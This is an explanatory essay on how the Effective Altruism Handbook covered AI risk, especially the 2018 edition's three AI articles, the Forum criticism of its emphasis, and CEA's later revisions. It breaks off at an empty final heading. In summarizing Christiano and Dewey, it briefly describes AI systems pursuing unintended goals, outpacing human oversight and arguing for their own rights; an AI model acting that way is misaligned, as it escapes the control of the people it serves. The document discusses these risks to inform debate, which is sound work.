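# AI risk in the Effective Altruism Handbook, from the second edition of 2018 to the third and after

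## The Handbook and what its 2018 edition said about AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The *Effective Altruism Handbook* is its introductory collection of essays and talks. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) publishes the Handbook and also runs the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

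In their introduction to Carey's *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (2015), the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill traced the movement to several groups with different interests. Since 2006, writers on the website LessWrong had discussed how to correct human biases in order to do more good. GiveWell had investigated how effective charities were since 2007. Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord and MacAskill launched in Oxford in 2009, asked its members to give away a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" became official only in December 2011, when CEA was founded.

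These groups brought different cause areas with them, the effective altruists' term for broad problems on which a person might spend money or a career. Comparing these areas to decide where effort does the most good is called cause prioritisation. In an interview with Five Books, a co-founder of several of the movement's organisations named three main areas: global health and development, factory farming, and making sure that the very long future goes well. The first two are near-term causes, since most of their benefits go to people or animals alive now or soon. The third rests on longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better should be among our most important moral aims today. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. Many of them include AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe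 through misuse or by pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

An introduction to the movement therefore has to decide how much room each cause gets, and CEA has made that decision several times:

- **April 2015.** Ryan Carey edited the first edition.
- **2 May 2018.** Max Dalton of CEA released the second, which he had compiled with Stefan Schubert. He changed some of its contents on 23 May.
- **May 2020.** Aaron Gertler published the first section of the third edition as posts on the EA Forum. The eight-part version came later.
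- **Mid-2022.** CEA replaced Gertler's version with a fourth.
- **After 2023.** CEA updated the Handbook again, following a call for input. Carey has since added a note to his 2015 post *Effective Altruism Handbook—Now Online* that directs readers to a 2025 edition.

### AI in the first edition

The 2015 book had 24 chapters and 135 pages, and very little of it was about AI. Singer and MacAskill listed extreme poverty, ill health, climate change, gender inequality, animal suffering and the risk of war among the world's problems, without mentioning AI. A chapter on human extinction discussed asteroids, engineered diseases, nuclear war and climate change, and referred to other risks only as "dangerous future technologies".

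AI appeared by name in two pieces by Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group working on the theory of safe AI. One was a paragraph in his survey of the movement's four "focus areas", and the other was a three-page chapter on MIRI in a closing section where each organisation made the case for itself.

Muehlhauser argued forcefully that the path our descendants take matters most, because future people vastly outnumber present ones. He saw smarter-than-human AI as the point at which we have the most leverage over that path. He called the research tractable, urgent and uncrowded, with perhaps fewer than five people working on it full time. He wrote that humanity's other efforts would be "moot" if nobody solved the problem of giving such systems desirable goals. But a newcomer in 2015 encountered this as the view of one of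 seven organisations, 27 pages after reading that poverty reduction was the movement's largest and most visible area.

### How CEA made the second edition

Three years later, Dalton thought the movement had learnt enough to need a new book. In *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition*, Dalton (2018) described how he and Schubert drew up a list of talks and articles, got the authors' permission, and had a "small army" of transcribers and copy-editors prepare the text as a 168-page ebook. CEA did not plan to print it, because Dalton worried that handing out physical copies of a mere collection might harm the movement's brand.

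Most of the pieces began as conference talks, and Dalton and Schubert (2018) warned readers in the *Effective Altruism Handbook* that the pieces were "occasionally informal". The selection had grown out of a series on CEA's website, effectivealtruism.org. When readers asked about it, Dalton explained that it therefore included only work that CEA had produced or that speakers had presented at CEA's events, which excluded excellent work from elsewhere.

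Dalton hoped the 2018 Handbook would become a reference point for newcomers, but recommended it for people who had already shown some interest, perhaps after a friend's pitch or a podcast. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* had come out in July 2015, three months after the first Handbook. It was the usual introduction for a few years, according to *EA Still Needs an Updated and Representative Introductory Guidebook* (Gaensbauer, 2019). *Doing Good Better* explained the principles, while the Handbook explored "where the principles might lead".

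The 2018 edition contained a good deal about AI. It had general pieces on method, such as the talk "Prospecting for Gold", and profiles of three causes: the long-term future, animal welfare, and global health. CEA had commissioned the profiles together, and each gave the case for its cause, some common worries about it, and reasons why a reader might choose something else. The part on causes also included talks and articles on biosecurity, government and AI. AI had three articles, more than either of the other two subjects, and the share of the pages they took up was the first thing critics pointed to.

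In the discussion under his announcement, Dalton named one of the three, Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2017 talk "What Does (and Doesn't) AI Mean for Effective Altruism?" The other two were very probably Paul Christiano's essay "Three Impacts of Machine Intelligence" and Daniel Dewey's talk "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". CEA published both on the website from which the Handbook grew, and its editors added a short summary at the top of each and a section on how to help at the end, as they did with Cotton-Barratt's talk.

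### Why the far future came first

None of the three articles argues at length that the far future matters. The Handbook makes that argument in its pieces on the long-term future, which start from the idea that, because the future may be so vast, an action's very long-run effects may be the main thing that determines whether it is the best action. The Global Priorities Institute's *Research Agenda* (2019) later called this idea "the longtermism paradigm".

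The philosopher Nick Beckstead, with Singer and Matt Wage, had set out the reasoning for beginners in the 2015 chapter on extinction. They argued that future generations matter as much as ours, and that there could be a great many of them, since the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Losing everyone who could have come after would therefore be the worst part of extinction, worse even than billions of painful deaths. They asked readers to imagine that the Toba supervolcano had wiped out humanity some 70,000 years ago. The deaths at the time would seem trivial compared with the loss of the 3,000 generations and 100 billion lives that would never have followed. Because the loss from extinction would be so large, they concluded, even a very small reduction in its probability is worth a lot.

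The obvious objection is that people who never exist lose nothing. The three authors replied that bringing a child into a short and miserable life is plainly bad for the child. If existence can harm a person but never benefit one, then having children is always wrong, since every birth carries some risk of harm and no possible benefit to the child to outweigh it. Most people reject that conclusion, so the authors thought they should also accept that existence can be a benefit. The reply is not decisive, because someone can hold that happy lives create no reason to bring them about and still allow parents' own interests to justify the risk. One commenter under Dalton's announcement thought it plausible that creating a happy person has no moral value, but added that there is a case for reducing catastrophic risks even so, because catastrophes also kill people who are already alive.

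The 2018 edition went further with Beckstead's "A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument". Nick Bostrom had argued that every year in which humanity fails to settle the stars wastes an astronomical number of possible lives, but that a catastrophe that prevents settlement altogether wastes far more, so reducing existential risk should come before speeding up progress. Beckstead shared the concern for the far future but drew a broader conclusion. He argued that what matters is improving the path along which civilisation develops. Preventing extinction is one way to do that, and smaller changes that last may be another.

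This leaves room for ordinary good works, whose effects may last a long time. Muehlhauser had noted in 2015 that Christiano was among those who thought nearer-term work might serve the far future better than direct efforts. It also makes AI matter even in scenarios where nobody dies. If the world survives but machines with worthless aims take control of it, that is a very bad change of path, and it is roughly the scenario Christiano describes.

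### Christiano: growth, wages and values

In *Three Impacts of Machine Intelligence*, Christiano put the chance of human-level AI within his lifetime at more than one in five. (CEA's site dates the essay to August 2013, but the essay mentions a 2014 video, "Humans Need Not Apply".) He expected AI to have three large effects and wanted people to discuss them separately.

One is much faster growth, by at least a factor of ten, so that four years might bring more change than the last two hundred. Suppose a year of human research halves the cost of the technology behind machine researchers. Once machines do that research, the next halving takes six months, the one after it three, then six weeks. The intervals add up to twelve months,

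$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12,$$

and progress becomes infinite within a year. Christiano did not believe this literally, since returns to research diminish at some point, but he expected the brake to bite only far beyond human level. He had two further reasons. Robots can build robots faster than people raise children. And growth has sped up before: the economy took over 1,500 years to double ten thousand years ago, about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth. He admitted that the last fifty years or so broke the trend, and took from the record only that nobody should be surprised by a much faster future.

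Christiano also expected wages to fall, probably very far. Automation has so far tended to complement human work, as carriages once gave horses more to do, but automation eventually replaced the horses. He predicted that when machines can do everything people can, most people will not work, and any income they have will come largely from owning machines. He considered this his most robust prediction and thought that, together with faster growth, it would be good for human welfare on the whole.

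The last effect is the one Christiano worried about, and he called it the most speculative. Unlike asteroids and tectonic plates, which change the future at random, people push it towards what they want, and almost nothing else has done so. Automated decision-making could end that. His example is PepsiCo, which today remains subject to human interests because it consists of people working for other people. An automated firm could go on maximising profit for its own sake. He argued that a few billion human managers could not keep up once they had to oversee the equivalent of trillions of knowledge workers. Most people would not much mind who held the resources, and the machines might argue persuasively that they deserved rights. Values that "were easily specified and instrumentally useful at the time" would then shape the future.

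Christiano expected gradual change, and his scenario has no villain. He thought coordination among regulators or researchers was more likely to prevent the third effect than the first two. He asks readers only for clearer discussion, but CEA added a section that directs them to a job board, a fund for the long-term future and careers advice from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose high-impact work.

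### Dewey: races, misaligned systems and a field to build

*Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) is a talk reporting on AI grant-making at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder close to the movement. Dewey, who ran that grant-making, told his audience that he had not designed the talk as "the perfect introduction" for people new to the subject, which makes it an odd choice for an introductory book.

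His central term was transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. He put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at more than 10 per cent, based on conversations with AI researchers. He then distinguished two kinds of danger. One kind, strategic risks, comes from what powerful actors do when they see such systems coming. Governments or companies might race each other or start a conflict to get in first, and the winner might use its advantage for its own benefit. Racing also makes accidents more likely, because time and money spent on safety can't be spent on getting ahead.

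Misalignment risks arise when people cannot get AI systems to reliably pursue what their operators intend. Dewey illustrated the problem with a picture of a panda, altered so that an image classifier mislabels it in a way no human would. He cautioned that this was a simple example and not the whole problem. The worry is about a world in which people exert most of their influence through such systems. He singled out two lines of research, reward learning and reliability. Most of what people care about is harder to measure than a bank balance, so in reward learning a system works out what people want by interacting with them, and acts cautiously while it is unsure. Reliability research aims to ensure that a system trained in a limited set of situations does not behave very differently in new ones.

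Dewey's answer to both dangers was field building. In case transformative AI arrives early, he wanted people to have already spent years working on these questions and criticising one another's work. A funder can at least measure whether a field is growing, even though it can't rerun the long-term future to see which intervention helps. The plan for technical research was fairly concrete, with grants to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, workshops, and a planned fellowship for doctoral students. On strategy, he admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field".

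Dewey also acknowledged that researchers disagreed. Some thought engineers would solve alignment in the ordinary course of making AI useful, while others saw many open problems and thought work on them should have started "yesterday". He thought it made sense to start anyway, since building a field and then finding the problems easier than feared "seems pretty good". That reasoning holds for a funder who has already settled on AI, but for a reader still choosing between causes, it leaves out that the same money and graduates could have gone to work on malaria or factory farming.

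When asked whether it would be better to slow AI down, Dewey said that the movement had no good way to do so and that much safety research needs fairly capable systems to work on. The talk itself suggests little that a general reader could do. In its closing note, CEA again refers readers to 80,000 Hours.

### Cotton-Barratt: a portfolio of timelines

Cotton-Barratt (2017), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came closest to addressing the ordinary reader. He began with four claims: that our actions may have their largest effects on the long-term future, that AI may be the most transformative technology ever developed, that we may be able to influence its development, and that it could plausibly arrive within a few decades. He found all four plausible, but treated them as assumptions and asked what would follow. Anyone who rejected one could still use the talk to understand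 how others in the movement thought.

He argued that this does not mean everybody should drop their work and turn to AI safety, a conclusion he called a cartoon. Machine-learning researchers disagreed widely about when high-level AI would come, and the best thing to do depends heavily on when it does.

| Years until transformative AI | The situation | What Cotton-Barratt recommended |
|---|---|---|
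| 0–10 | The important actors are probably identifiable; there is no time for a doctorate | People already in a position to help should do so; many others may have no useful way in |
| 10–25 | There is time for whole careers | Learn, build networks and institutions, and start academic fields |
| 25–60 | Today's experts may have retired and their paradigms shifted | Lay solid foundations, in technical work and in governance |
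| Over 60 | Something else may have transformed society first | Build broad institutions that help later people think well, and attend to other big changes |

The first of these windows closes in 2027. By October 2025, MacAskill was urging the movement in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) to take on the whole transition to a world with artificial general intelligence, which goes well beyond traditional AI safety work.

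Cotton-Barratt considered simpler policies before settling on his own. Doing only what helps on every timeline risks missing the best opportunities, which people may notice only when they have a concrete scenario in mind. Preparing for the most likely date ignores leverage, which is roughly how much a year of one's work would change the outcome if that scenario came true. Choosing the scenario with the highest product of probability and leverage is better, but it can go wrong when many people do it separately. Suppose a short timeline has a 10 per cent chance and a leverage of 5, and a long one has a 40 per cent chance and a leverage of 1. The products are 0.5 and 0.4, so everyone picks the short timeline, even after the most useful work on it has been done.

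He proposed that the movement discuss probabilities, leverage and diminishing returns together, agree roughly on an ideal portfolio, and let each person work on the shortfalls they were best placed to correct. In his example, Hermione may be better than Harry and Ron at all three of their tasks, but she can do only one. He thought each project should normally focus on one main scenario and avoid making the others worse. For instance, someone who shouts that AI is definitely coming in five years will have used up the public's patience if it comes in twenty-five.

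Cotton-Barratt concluded that AI "isn't the one thing that everyone has to pay attention to", and his advice to individuals was correspondingly mild. He suggested they ask themselves whether they could seriously become safety researchers, and ask other people too, since self-confidence varies. He said most would not have the skills and should not quit their jobs, but they could give money, help build institutions, or put some of their effort into work that would matter if one of the four assumptions were false. He also advised people to tell others their real reasons for a belief, even when the reason is a blog post by someone clever.

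That claim is much more modest than Muehlhauser's 2015 pitch, but it comes after the four assumptions, which the other articles support unevenly. Beckstead argued for the first and Christiano for the second. Dewey's account of field building gives some support to the third, though he conceded that growing a field might be the wrong goal. For the fourth, the articles offered Christiano's estimate of one in five, Dewey's conversations with researchers, and a graph of expert guesses that Cotton-Barratt showed to stress how little anyone knew.

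## The case against the 2018 edition

The first readers to respond on the EA Forum mostly pointed out small errors. JoshP, a Forum user, checked every link in the PDF and listed the dead ones, and another reader objected to stray full stops. Several were pleased, and one called the content high-quality and "representative of current EA priorities". But about five hours after the release, JoshP also asked how CEA had chosen its causes, given how much of the book was about AI and the long-run future, and why a book with that emphasis ended by recommending *Doing Good Better* and Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, neither of which is mainly about the far future.

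The discussion on Facebook was much more critical. A Forum user posted a link to it on the evening of 3 May, and a few hours later a commenter who had followed both discussions set out the objections on the Forum. The commenter had been disappointed from the start but had kept quiet "out of a desire to not rock the boat". Dalton answered the same day, partly with replies he had already given on Facebook. The critics objected to how much space the book gave AI, how it treated other causes, the name CEA gave it, and how few people CEA had consulted.

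### How much room AI took

By the commenter's count, AI took up 45.7 per cent of the pages on causes. This count excluded the pieces on method, so AI's share of the whole book was smaller. The commenter did not list which articles counted as AI, but they were presumably the three by Christiano, Dewey and Cotton-Barratt.

The commenter added in brackets that they "didn't count" the articles on animals and global poverty "toward the page count", which makes the figure harder to interpret. This may only mean that AI's total left out the passages about humanity's future in those two articles, in which case 45.7 per cent is AI's share of the part on causes. But if the commenter dropped both articles from that part altogether, the figure is too high. For example, if AI had 32 pages out of 70 (45.7 per cent) and the two articles filled another 20, AI's share of the full 90 pages would be about 36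 per cent. The commenter wrote of "the entire causes sections", so 45.7 per cent is probably the real share. Either way, nobody on the Forum disputed that AI had more room than any other cause.

The commenter thought readers would conclude that the community had reached a consensus and that AI risk was clearly at the top. That impression could also affect what newcomers thought they could do. On 3 May another reader took the shift from *Doing Good Better* to the new Handbook as a sign that there were two types of effective altruism. One focuses on global health and farm animals, where the evidence is fairly direct and people can contribute with donations or general competence. The other focuses on AI and biosecurity, where the evidence is more speculative and the work rewards specific skills and graduate education. Others replied that global health and farm animal welfare differ more than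 this suggests. Still, if the contrast is even roughly right, a book weighted towards AI gives most newcomers less to do. Cotton-Barratt himself had said that most people would not have the skills for safety research.

The commenter thought CEA could, with little sacrifice, give AI risk just as much emphasis without being so "jarring" as to spend three chapters on it.

Dalton replied that CEA did not think AI safety was the only thing to work on and had not meant to push it as such. He defended including several articles, saying that AI was an unusual cause and easy to misunderstand, but offered to discuss merging them in some way so that "AI dominates the contents page less". A merger would have met the commenter's request fairly well, but it would have done less for anyone who objected to the number of pages, since the merged article could be as long as the original three combined.

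### Doubts about the other causes

The commenter credited Catherine Low with observing that, in both the animal article and the global poverty article, more than half the text explained why a reader might not choose that cause. Much of that text was about the far future. This seems a more serious charge than the page count, because a reader who skipped the AI articles would still find, in the only article on global poverty, a long list of reasons to work on something else.

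CEA has edited the poverty article since 2018, but it still nearly matches Low's description. A little under half of *Cause profile global health and development* gives reasons for choosing another cause, and nearly half of those reasons concern the long-term future. The introduction recommends global health and development to people who doubt that they can influence the longer-term future, who give less weight to animal suffering, or who want strong evidence of impact.

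The passage on the future is also a short defence of longtermism, in an article that a newcomer might read to learn about malaria. It starts with person-affecting views, on which an action is good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone. It then brings in the non-identity problem. A government's policies affect who meets and marries, and therefore which children are born. Suppose a policy leaves people a century from now worse off, but those people would never have existed without it. On a person-affecting view the policy has harmed none of them, which the profile calls "highly counterintuitive" and treats as a possible reason to reject such views. The profile also responds to the worry that nobody can reliably shape the far future, using the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who may have prevented a nuclear war by judging a missile warning to be false.

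The animal article, Jess Whittlestone's *Cause profile animal welfare* (2017), is harder to check because other authors have since updated it. It followed the same plan, but the reasons against prioritizing animal welfare now take up well under half of the text, which shows little about the version Low read. The last reason is still that work on the long-run future might do more good.

Dalton replied that the reasons against were part of a plan shared by these two profiles and the one on the long-term future. He had wanted to show how many assumptions lie behind any choice of cause, "rather than to illicitly push the long-term future". He apologised for how the articles had come across.

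The common plan explains why the poverty article raised so many doubts. But as Dalton himself said, CEA had not commissioned profiles of AI, biosecurity or government, and the articles on those subjects had a different structure. So poverty and animals each had one article with a section of reasons to work on something else, while AI had three articles and no such section. Cotton-Barratt's warning that AI was not everyone's job only partly made up for this.

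Dalton conceded more to a reader he addressed as Tom, who had suggested other articles on poverty and animals. He agreed that CEA should probably change the existing ones, and said he had made another mistake by not reconsidering the selection when the project changed from a website series to an ebook. He hoped that new articles would also weaken the impression that "AI follows obviously from a long-term future focus".

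### The name

Much of this would have mattered less if CEA had presented the book as its own opinion. The commenter would have preferred the title "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism", and agreed with a critic on Facebook who found it "pretty disingenuous" to represent CEA's views as those of the whole community. The commenter accepted that CEA and 80,000 Hours had a right to strong opinions about causes and had worked hard for their central place in the movement. But the commenter objected that CEA was using its position to "dominate the conversation" and then claiming a consensus.

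Another critic put the point more exactly, telling the reader who had called the content representative that CEA was "smuggling" its view of what the movement's priorities should be into a message about what they were. Dalton's replies give the charge some support. On 3 May he told JoshP that CEA's "current best guess" favoured a variety of attempts to improve the long-term future, and that this explained the choices in the Handbook. That is a good way to choose articles for a book of recommendations, but his announcement had described the pieces as covering "some of the key ideas in the effective altruism community". A newcomer could not tell which ideas were the community's and which reflected CEA's best guess.

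The critics could not easily say whose priorities the handbook should match, because the movement has no agreed membership. The commenter cited a survey in which AI was well behind poverty, but admitted that any decision about whose opinions to count was likely to be circular.

Dalton did not think the name was much of a change. He argued that the 2015 book was also a CEA selection called the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, and that such a book would continue to exist unless Carey took it down. He thought the new version was better and saw some value in openly replacing the old one. The precedent is weaker than he suggested. The first edition had very little on AI and let each organisation make its own case, so readers had less reason to mind who had chosen the chapters.

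But he understood why people worried. He promised that the title page and introduction would make clear that the book was a CEA project, and that the introduction would add that others in the community would have selected different essays. He thought "the Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Handbook" might be the best title if he could satisfy most of the critics by changing the contents; otherwise, CEA would rebrand the book.

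### Whom CEA had asked

Dalton's announcement mentions consulting only Carey, about whether it was time for a new edition. A commenter whom Dalton addressed as Evan, very probably Gaensbauer, thought CEA should have treated the Handbook as a compromise between several organisations. Under his proposal, CEA would leave out the judgements on which it currently differed from the community, argue for them on the Forum, and add them to a later edition if it won people over. He thought this would serve CEA's own interest in spreading the movement's ideas without distortion, which CEA called fidelity. In his view, CEA's critics believed they were protecting the message from CEA. If they stopped trusting CEA, they would stop cooperating with it, and CEA could not spread the message faithfully alone.

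Another comment suggested that CEA show drafts to organisations such as GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators, which are central to the movement even though they don't have "effective altruism" in their names. It did not propose a vote by every self-described effective altruist.

Dalton conceded this complaint most fully. On 7 May he apologised for not seeking broader consultation earlier, writing that "this was clearly a mistake", and said he would now ask other organisations what to include. But he doubted that any version could please everyone, and he thought democracy was a poor way to make editorial decisions, especially when the "electorate" of effective altruism was so ill-defined. If a full compromise failed, he would release a CEA-branded book that incorporated most of the feedback. His critic replied within minutes that it made sense to consult some key organisations without a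 democratic process. Dalton also delayed updating a prominent Forum link, which still led to older introductory material, until there was more agreement on promoting the new book.

### The revision that CEA promised

After the changes of 23 May, Dalton reported that all the "more minor changes" were complete, and that he planned to add four pieces:

- the framework that 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems;
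- a forthcoming article by 80,000 Hours on how the community can coordinate, including the portfolio approach;
- summaries by the Sentience Institute, a research group concerned with animals, of what it calls foundational questions;
- David Roodman's research for GiveWell on the "worm wars", a dispute about how much good it does to treat children for parasitic worms.

The list addressed the criticism fairly directly. None of the four pieces was specifically about AI, and two would have given animals and global health more space. Dalton did not propose removing any AI articles, so AI's share would have fallen only because the book grew. He also considered shortening some of the three cause profiles and adding detail to the one on the long-term future. He wrote that the larger edits "might take a couple of months".

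They did not appear. In a later update, Dalton said that CEA had "deprioritized" the next edition because of a change of leadership and the launch of a new Forum, and could not commit to a release date. CEA had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019. Dalton was the last, taking over on an interim basis in January 2019.

A year after the release, Gaensbauer tried to restart the discussion because a resolvable dispute "appeared to be left unfinished". He wrote that many effective altruists still preferred *Doing Good Better* as an introduction, although it was by then out of date. Gertler, who had taken over Dalton's post, replied that CEA knew the Handbook was not ideal and had consulted a few people with expertise in different causes, but had released no edits and was unsure how much priority to give the project. Jon Behar, who worked for The Life You Can Save,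 a non-profit that promotes effective giving, shared many of the concerns about the choice of content. Another reader, Michael Chen, did not object to the emphasis on the far future but found the book hard to read, because lightly edited transcripts of talks "don't make for great reading material".

CEA eventually publicly accepted most of the critics' case. On its web page *Mistakes we've made*, last updated in January 2024, CEA admits that the 2018 Handbook contained little about why many effective altruists prioritise global health and animals, and that it focused on AI far more than on any other cause. CEA had presented the book as representing the movement's thinking, but it "actually represented the views of some of CEA's staff". CEA thinks it should either have changed the content or made clear what the content was meant to represent.

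The entry is one of five under the heading "representation". Another concerns effectivealtruism.org, whose reading list covered several longtermist causes but left out global poverty from late 2017 until early 2021. The others concern two series of conferences and an advanced course. This record makes it hard to attribute the balance of the 2018 Handbook to one editor's haste. CEA lists as remedies for the Handbook that it consulted more widely, made edits identifying the book as its own project, and used the feedback in a later version. The entry omits the four promised articles and the two years that passed before Gertler published the first part of a new edition.

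## Why CEA gave AI more space, and whose priorities count

CEA's admission was about what the 2018 Handbook claimed to represent, and it doesn't imply that the Handbook gave AI too many pages. The editors based one argument for giving AI more space on how hard it is to explain, and another on the purpose of an introduction to the movement. CEA used versions of both when it wrote the fourth edition in 2022.

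### The editors' case

A newcomer can easily see that a bed net protects a sleeping child from the mosquitoes that spread malaria, so only the cost and the evidence need explaining. The case for working on AI risk has more steps: machines may become very capable, they may pursue aims nobody intended, and work done now may change the outcome. A reader who misunderstands any of these steps may dismiss the whole case. Dalton hoped that several articles would give people the background and nuance they needed.

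Gertler's later experience gives this some support. He led two introductory fellowships, roughly eight-week discussion courses that local groups and CEA run for newcomers. Longtermism, and AI specifically, took more explanation than the near-term causes. Population ethics, which asks among other things how to value people who may never exist, took up most of a week. Participants were intensely interested in pandemic prevention, which CEA also counts as a longtermist cause, because it related to their own lives. Two groups are a small sample, but they suggest that some of the difficulty is specific to AI.

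The argument justifies explaining AI risk well, but a good explanation may not need many pages. One essay written for beginners might have explained it better than three pieces written for other occasions. The argument also does not depend on how important AI is. An editor who ranked AI last among the major causes could still give it the longest chapter because it was the hardest to follow. Readers would not know the editor's reason, and would probably assume that the longest chapter covered the most important cause.

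Dalton also thought the long-term future was more important. He told JoshP that "difficult calls about cause prioritization" were a core part of effective altruism and that CEA had to make them when it chose the contents. When a reader wondered whether to recommend the Handbook or *Doing Good Better*, he wrote that the Handbook better reflected CEA's current understanding of which causes to prioritise.

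This is the better of the two arguments. Effective altruists ask people to compare causes and accept the result even if it seems odd. A book that taught the method and then gave every cause equal space would hide what many experienced people had concluded from it. Newcomers might join to fight malaria and later discover that the leading organisations mostly wanted people to work on something else. Michael Plant, a philosopher who does not consider longtermist work the priority, had complained in 2017 of a "marketing gap" between how the movement's organisations presented effective altruism and what they believed. Cutting AI from the Handbook would have widened that gap. Plant, however, wanted to close it by having the central organisations represent the various answers thoughtful and dedicated people had reached.

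But an editor who wants to report the conclusions of careful comparison has to choose whose comparisons to use, and those available in 2018 had very different results.

### The survey and the headcount

The commenter who had counted the AI pages cited the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in the movement, in which AI was the top cause for 16 per cent of respondents. The commenter suggested that respondents employed full time at a non-profit might stand in for full-time effective altruists. In that group, 11.26 per cent put AI first, 44.22 per cent poverty and 6.46 per cent animal welfare. The commenter admitted to being biased towards using these results, and had some sympathy for giving more weight to people who work on effective altruism full time.

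Another reader objected that employment at any non-profit was a poor proxy for working at an effective altruist organisation, and counted the staff of such organisations instead. The reader included every organisation that had posted an update in roughly the last six issues of the EA Newsletter, but left out advisers, founders, volunteers, freelancers and interns. Part-time staff counted the same as full-time staff, and everyone at an organisation was counted under its main focus. Of the 189 people at 17 organisations, 124 (66 per cent) worked at organisations focused on the far future, 42 (22 per cent) on global poverty, and 23 (12 per cent) on animals.

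The reader was "pretty sure" that AI made up most of the far-future work, so giving AI 45 per cent of the space would not be far off if the Handbook were meant to mirror full-time attention. But a bare majority of the 66 per cent working on the far future would be only about 33 per cent of the total. To match the book, about 70 per cent of the far-future staff would have to work on AI.

The most serious objection was that the method left out people who act on the movement's ideas elsewhere, since someone who wants to do the most good may well join a development charity or a government. Oxfam has no reason to send updates to the EA Newsletter, so its staff could never appear in the count, and replying that people who work on poverty aren't really effective altruists would be circular. A second critic listed missing animal groups. Sentience Politics had posted updates in 2016 and 2017, and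 the newsletter had advertised jobs at the Good Food Institute and the Humane League. This critic also wanted to include people who earn money to donate it, since donations seemed more useful for farm animals than for the long-term future.

Had the count included sixty more people at poverty or animal organisations, the far future's share would have fallen to just below half. Another commenter pointed out that the survey had separate categories for rationality and for work on the movement itself. The headcount instead put CEA, 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, under the far future. Moving those 33 people out of that category lowers its share of the 189 to 48 per cent. The count probably reflected staffing at the movement's best-known organisations fairly well, but it was a poor guide to where people with effective altruist motives worked,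 because poverty had large institutions outside the movement and AI safety had very few.

The reader who made the count called it "more an indicative sample than a census", but did not expect the errors to change the conclusion. They had used the newsletter to save time, and hoped that stating their method would prevent suspicion of cherry-picking. They also doubted that a headcount should decide how to divide the Handbook, or that it was clear which community the book should represent. But they believed that the most involved people favoured the far future, and AI in particular, because those people had "better access to the balance of reason". If that is true, an editor has a reason to follow the most involved people regardless of how many there are.

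### Expert opinion

Dalton adopted a more careful version of this view. In a 2022 Forum discussion about whether effective altruism had become another name for longtermism, he wrote that where CEA had to divide up content, as in the Handbook, he wanted the content to represent the range of expert views on cause prioritisation. He did not have good data on those views, but his best guess was that they leaned towards longtermist or existential-risk work, "maybe 70-80%". He wanted someone to survey everyone who had spent more than a year thinking about cause prioritisation with an open mind and attention to the scale of problems. He had tried to commission such a survey a couple of times without success.

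Linch, a Forum user who described himself as strongly longtermist, replied that such a survey would have a selection bias, because people who spend years comparing causes tend to suspect already that the best cause is obscure and hard to find. Someone who heard of effective altruism in 2013 and immediately began earning money to give to the global poor would have had less reason to spend a year on the question, and so would be less likely to count as an expert. Linch compared this with philosophers of religion, who are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. He thought this shouldn't change anyone's mind about God, since believers have more reason to enter the field and the difference reflects who chose to study religion more than what studying it shows.

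Others in the discussion added that most jobs in cause prioritisation had been at places with a longtermist outlook, so hiring could create a consensus. If the Future of Humanity Institute hired another hundred people who shared its worldview, a poll would shift without any new evidence. People who disagreed with the prevailing answer might also leave, which is easier for those who want to work on animals or development because they can do so without the movement.

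Many effective altruists did not start as longtermists, which weakens the analogy with theism. In the 2019 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities, the research group that now runs it, found that 42 per cent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future, each nearly a quarter of all respondents. So some people changed their minds after engaging with the arguments, or at least with the people who made them. But the survey could not reach those who had heard the same arguments, rejected them and left. Global poverty also had many supporters to begin with, so there were many who could move away from it. Rethink Priorities warned against overestimating the relationship between involvement and choice of cause.

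Dalton largely accepted the objection. He agreed that the method would be "a minefield" and that the survey would favour people who find cause prioritisation hard. He found it hard himself, and asked whether that was really contentious. He wrote that deferring to experts would not solve the problem, because CEA would still have to choose them. But he preferred a flawed survey to following the best guess of CEA's staff, most of whom had not "engaged deeply with all of the arguments". This was a considerable change from 2018, when he had defended the Handbook's contents by citing CEA's best guess. After more research, he also lowered his estimate of the lean towards longtermist work to about 60 per cent.

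### The fourth edition's split

The fourth edition came out the same year. In its announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism said that roughly 50 per cent of the content covered core principles, 30 per cent longtermism and existential risk, 10 per cent animal welfare and 10 per cent global health and wellbeing. Excluding the principles, the causes split 60, 20 and 20 per cent, which matches Dalton's revised estimate. AI made up only part of the 30 per cent, but CEA did not publish the exact share, so it cannot be compared directly with the 45.7 per cent of 2018.

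CEA's first reason was that it mainly wanted to explain each area well, which meant giving AI somewhat more room than bed nets. It also wanted to roughly represent people who had been involved for a long time. It gave some weight to the movement's founders, highly engaged members and experts on cause prioritisation, but not too much to the full sample of survey respondents. Based on "rough research", CEA had the impression that each of these three groups would on average assign more than 60 per cent of the movement's future resources to longtermist causes.

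The last consideration weighed against giving AI more space. CEA did not want to emphasise any area so much that newcomers could "read the room" and conclude that they were meant to believe in it, and the 2018 critics had feared much the same. CEA admitted that the split still risked this, and tried to offset it with criticism of each cause, a chapter that encouraged readers to form their own views, and several ways of thinking about what to do next.

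CEA's reasoning is open and mostly sensible, but it depends heavily on the 60 per cent figure. CEA did not publish the research behind that figure, and the newest survey does not support it for highly engaged members.

### What the newest survey found

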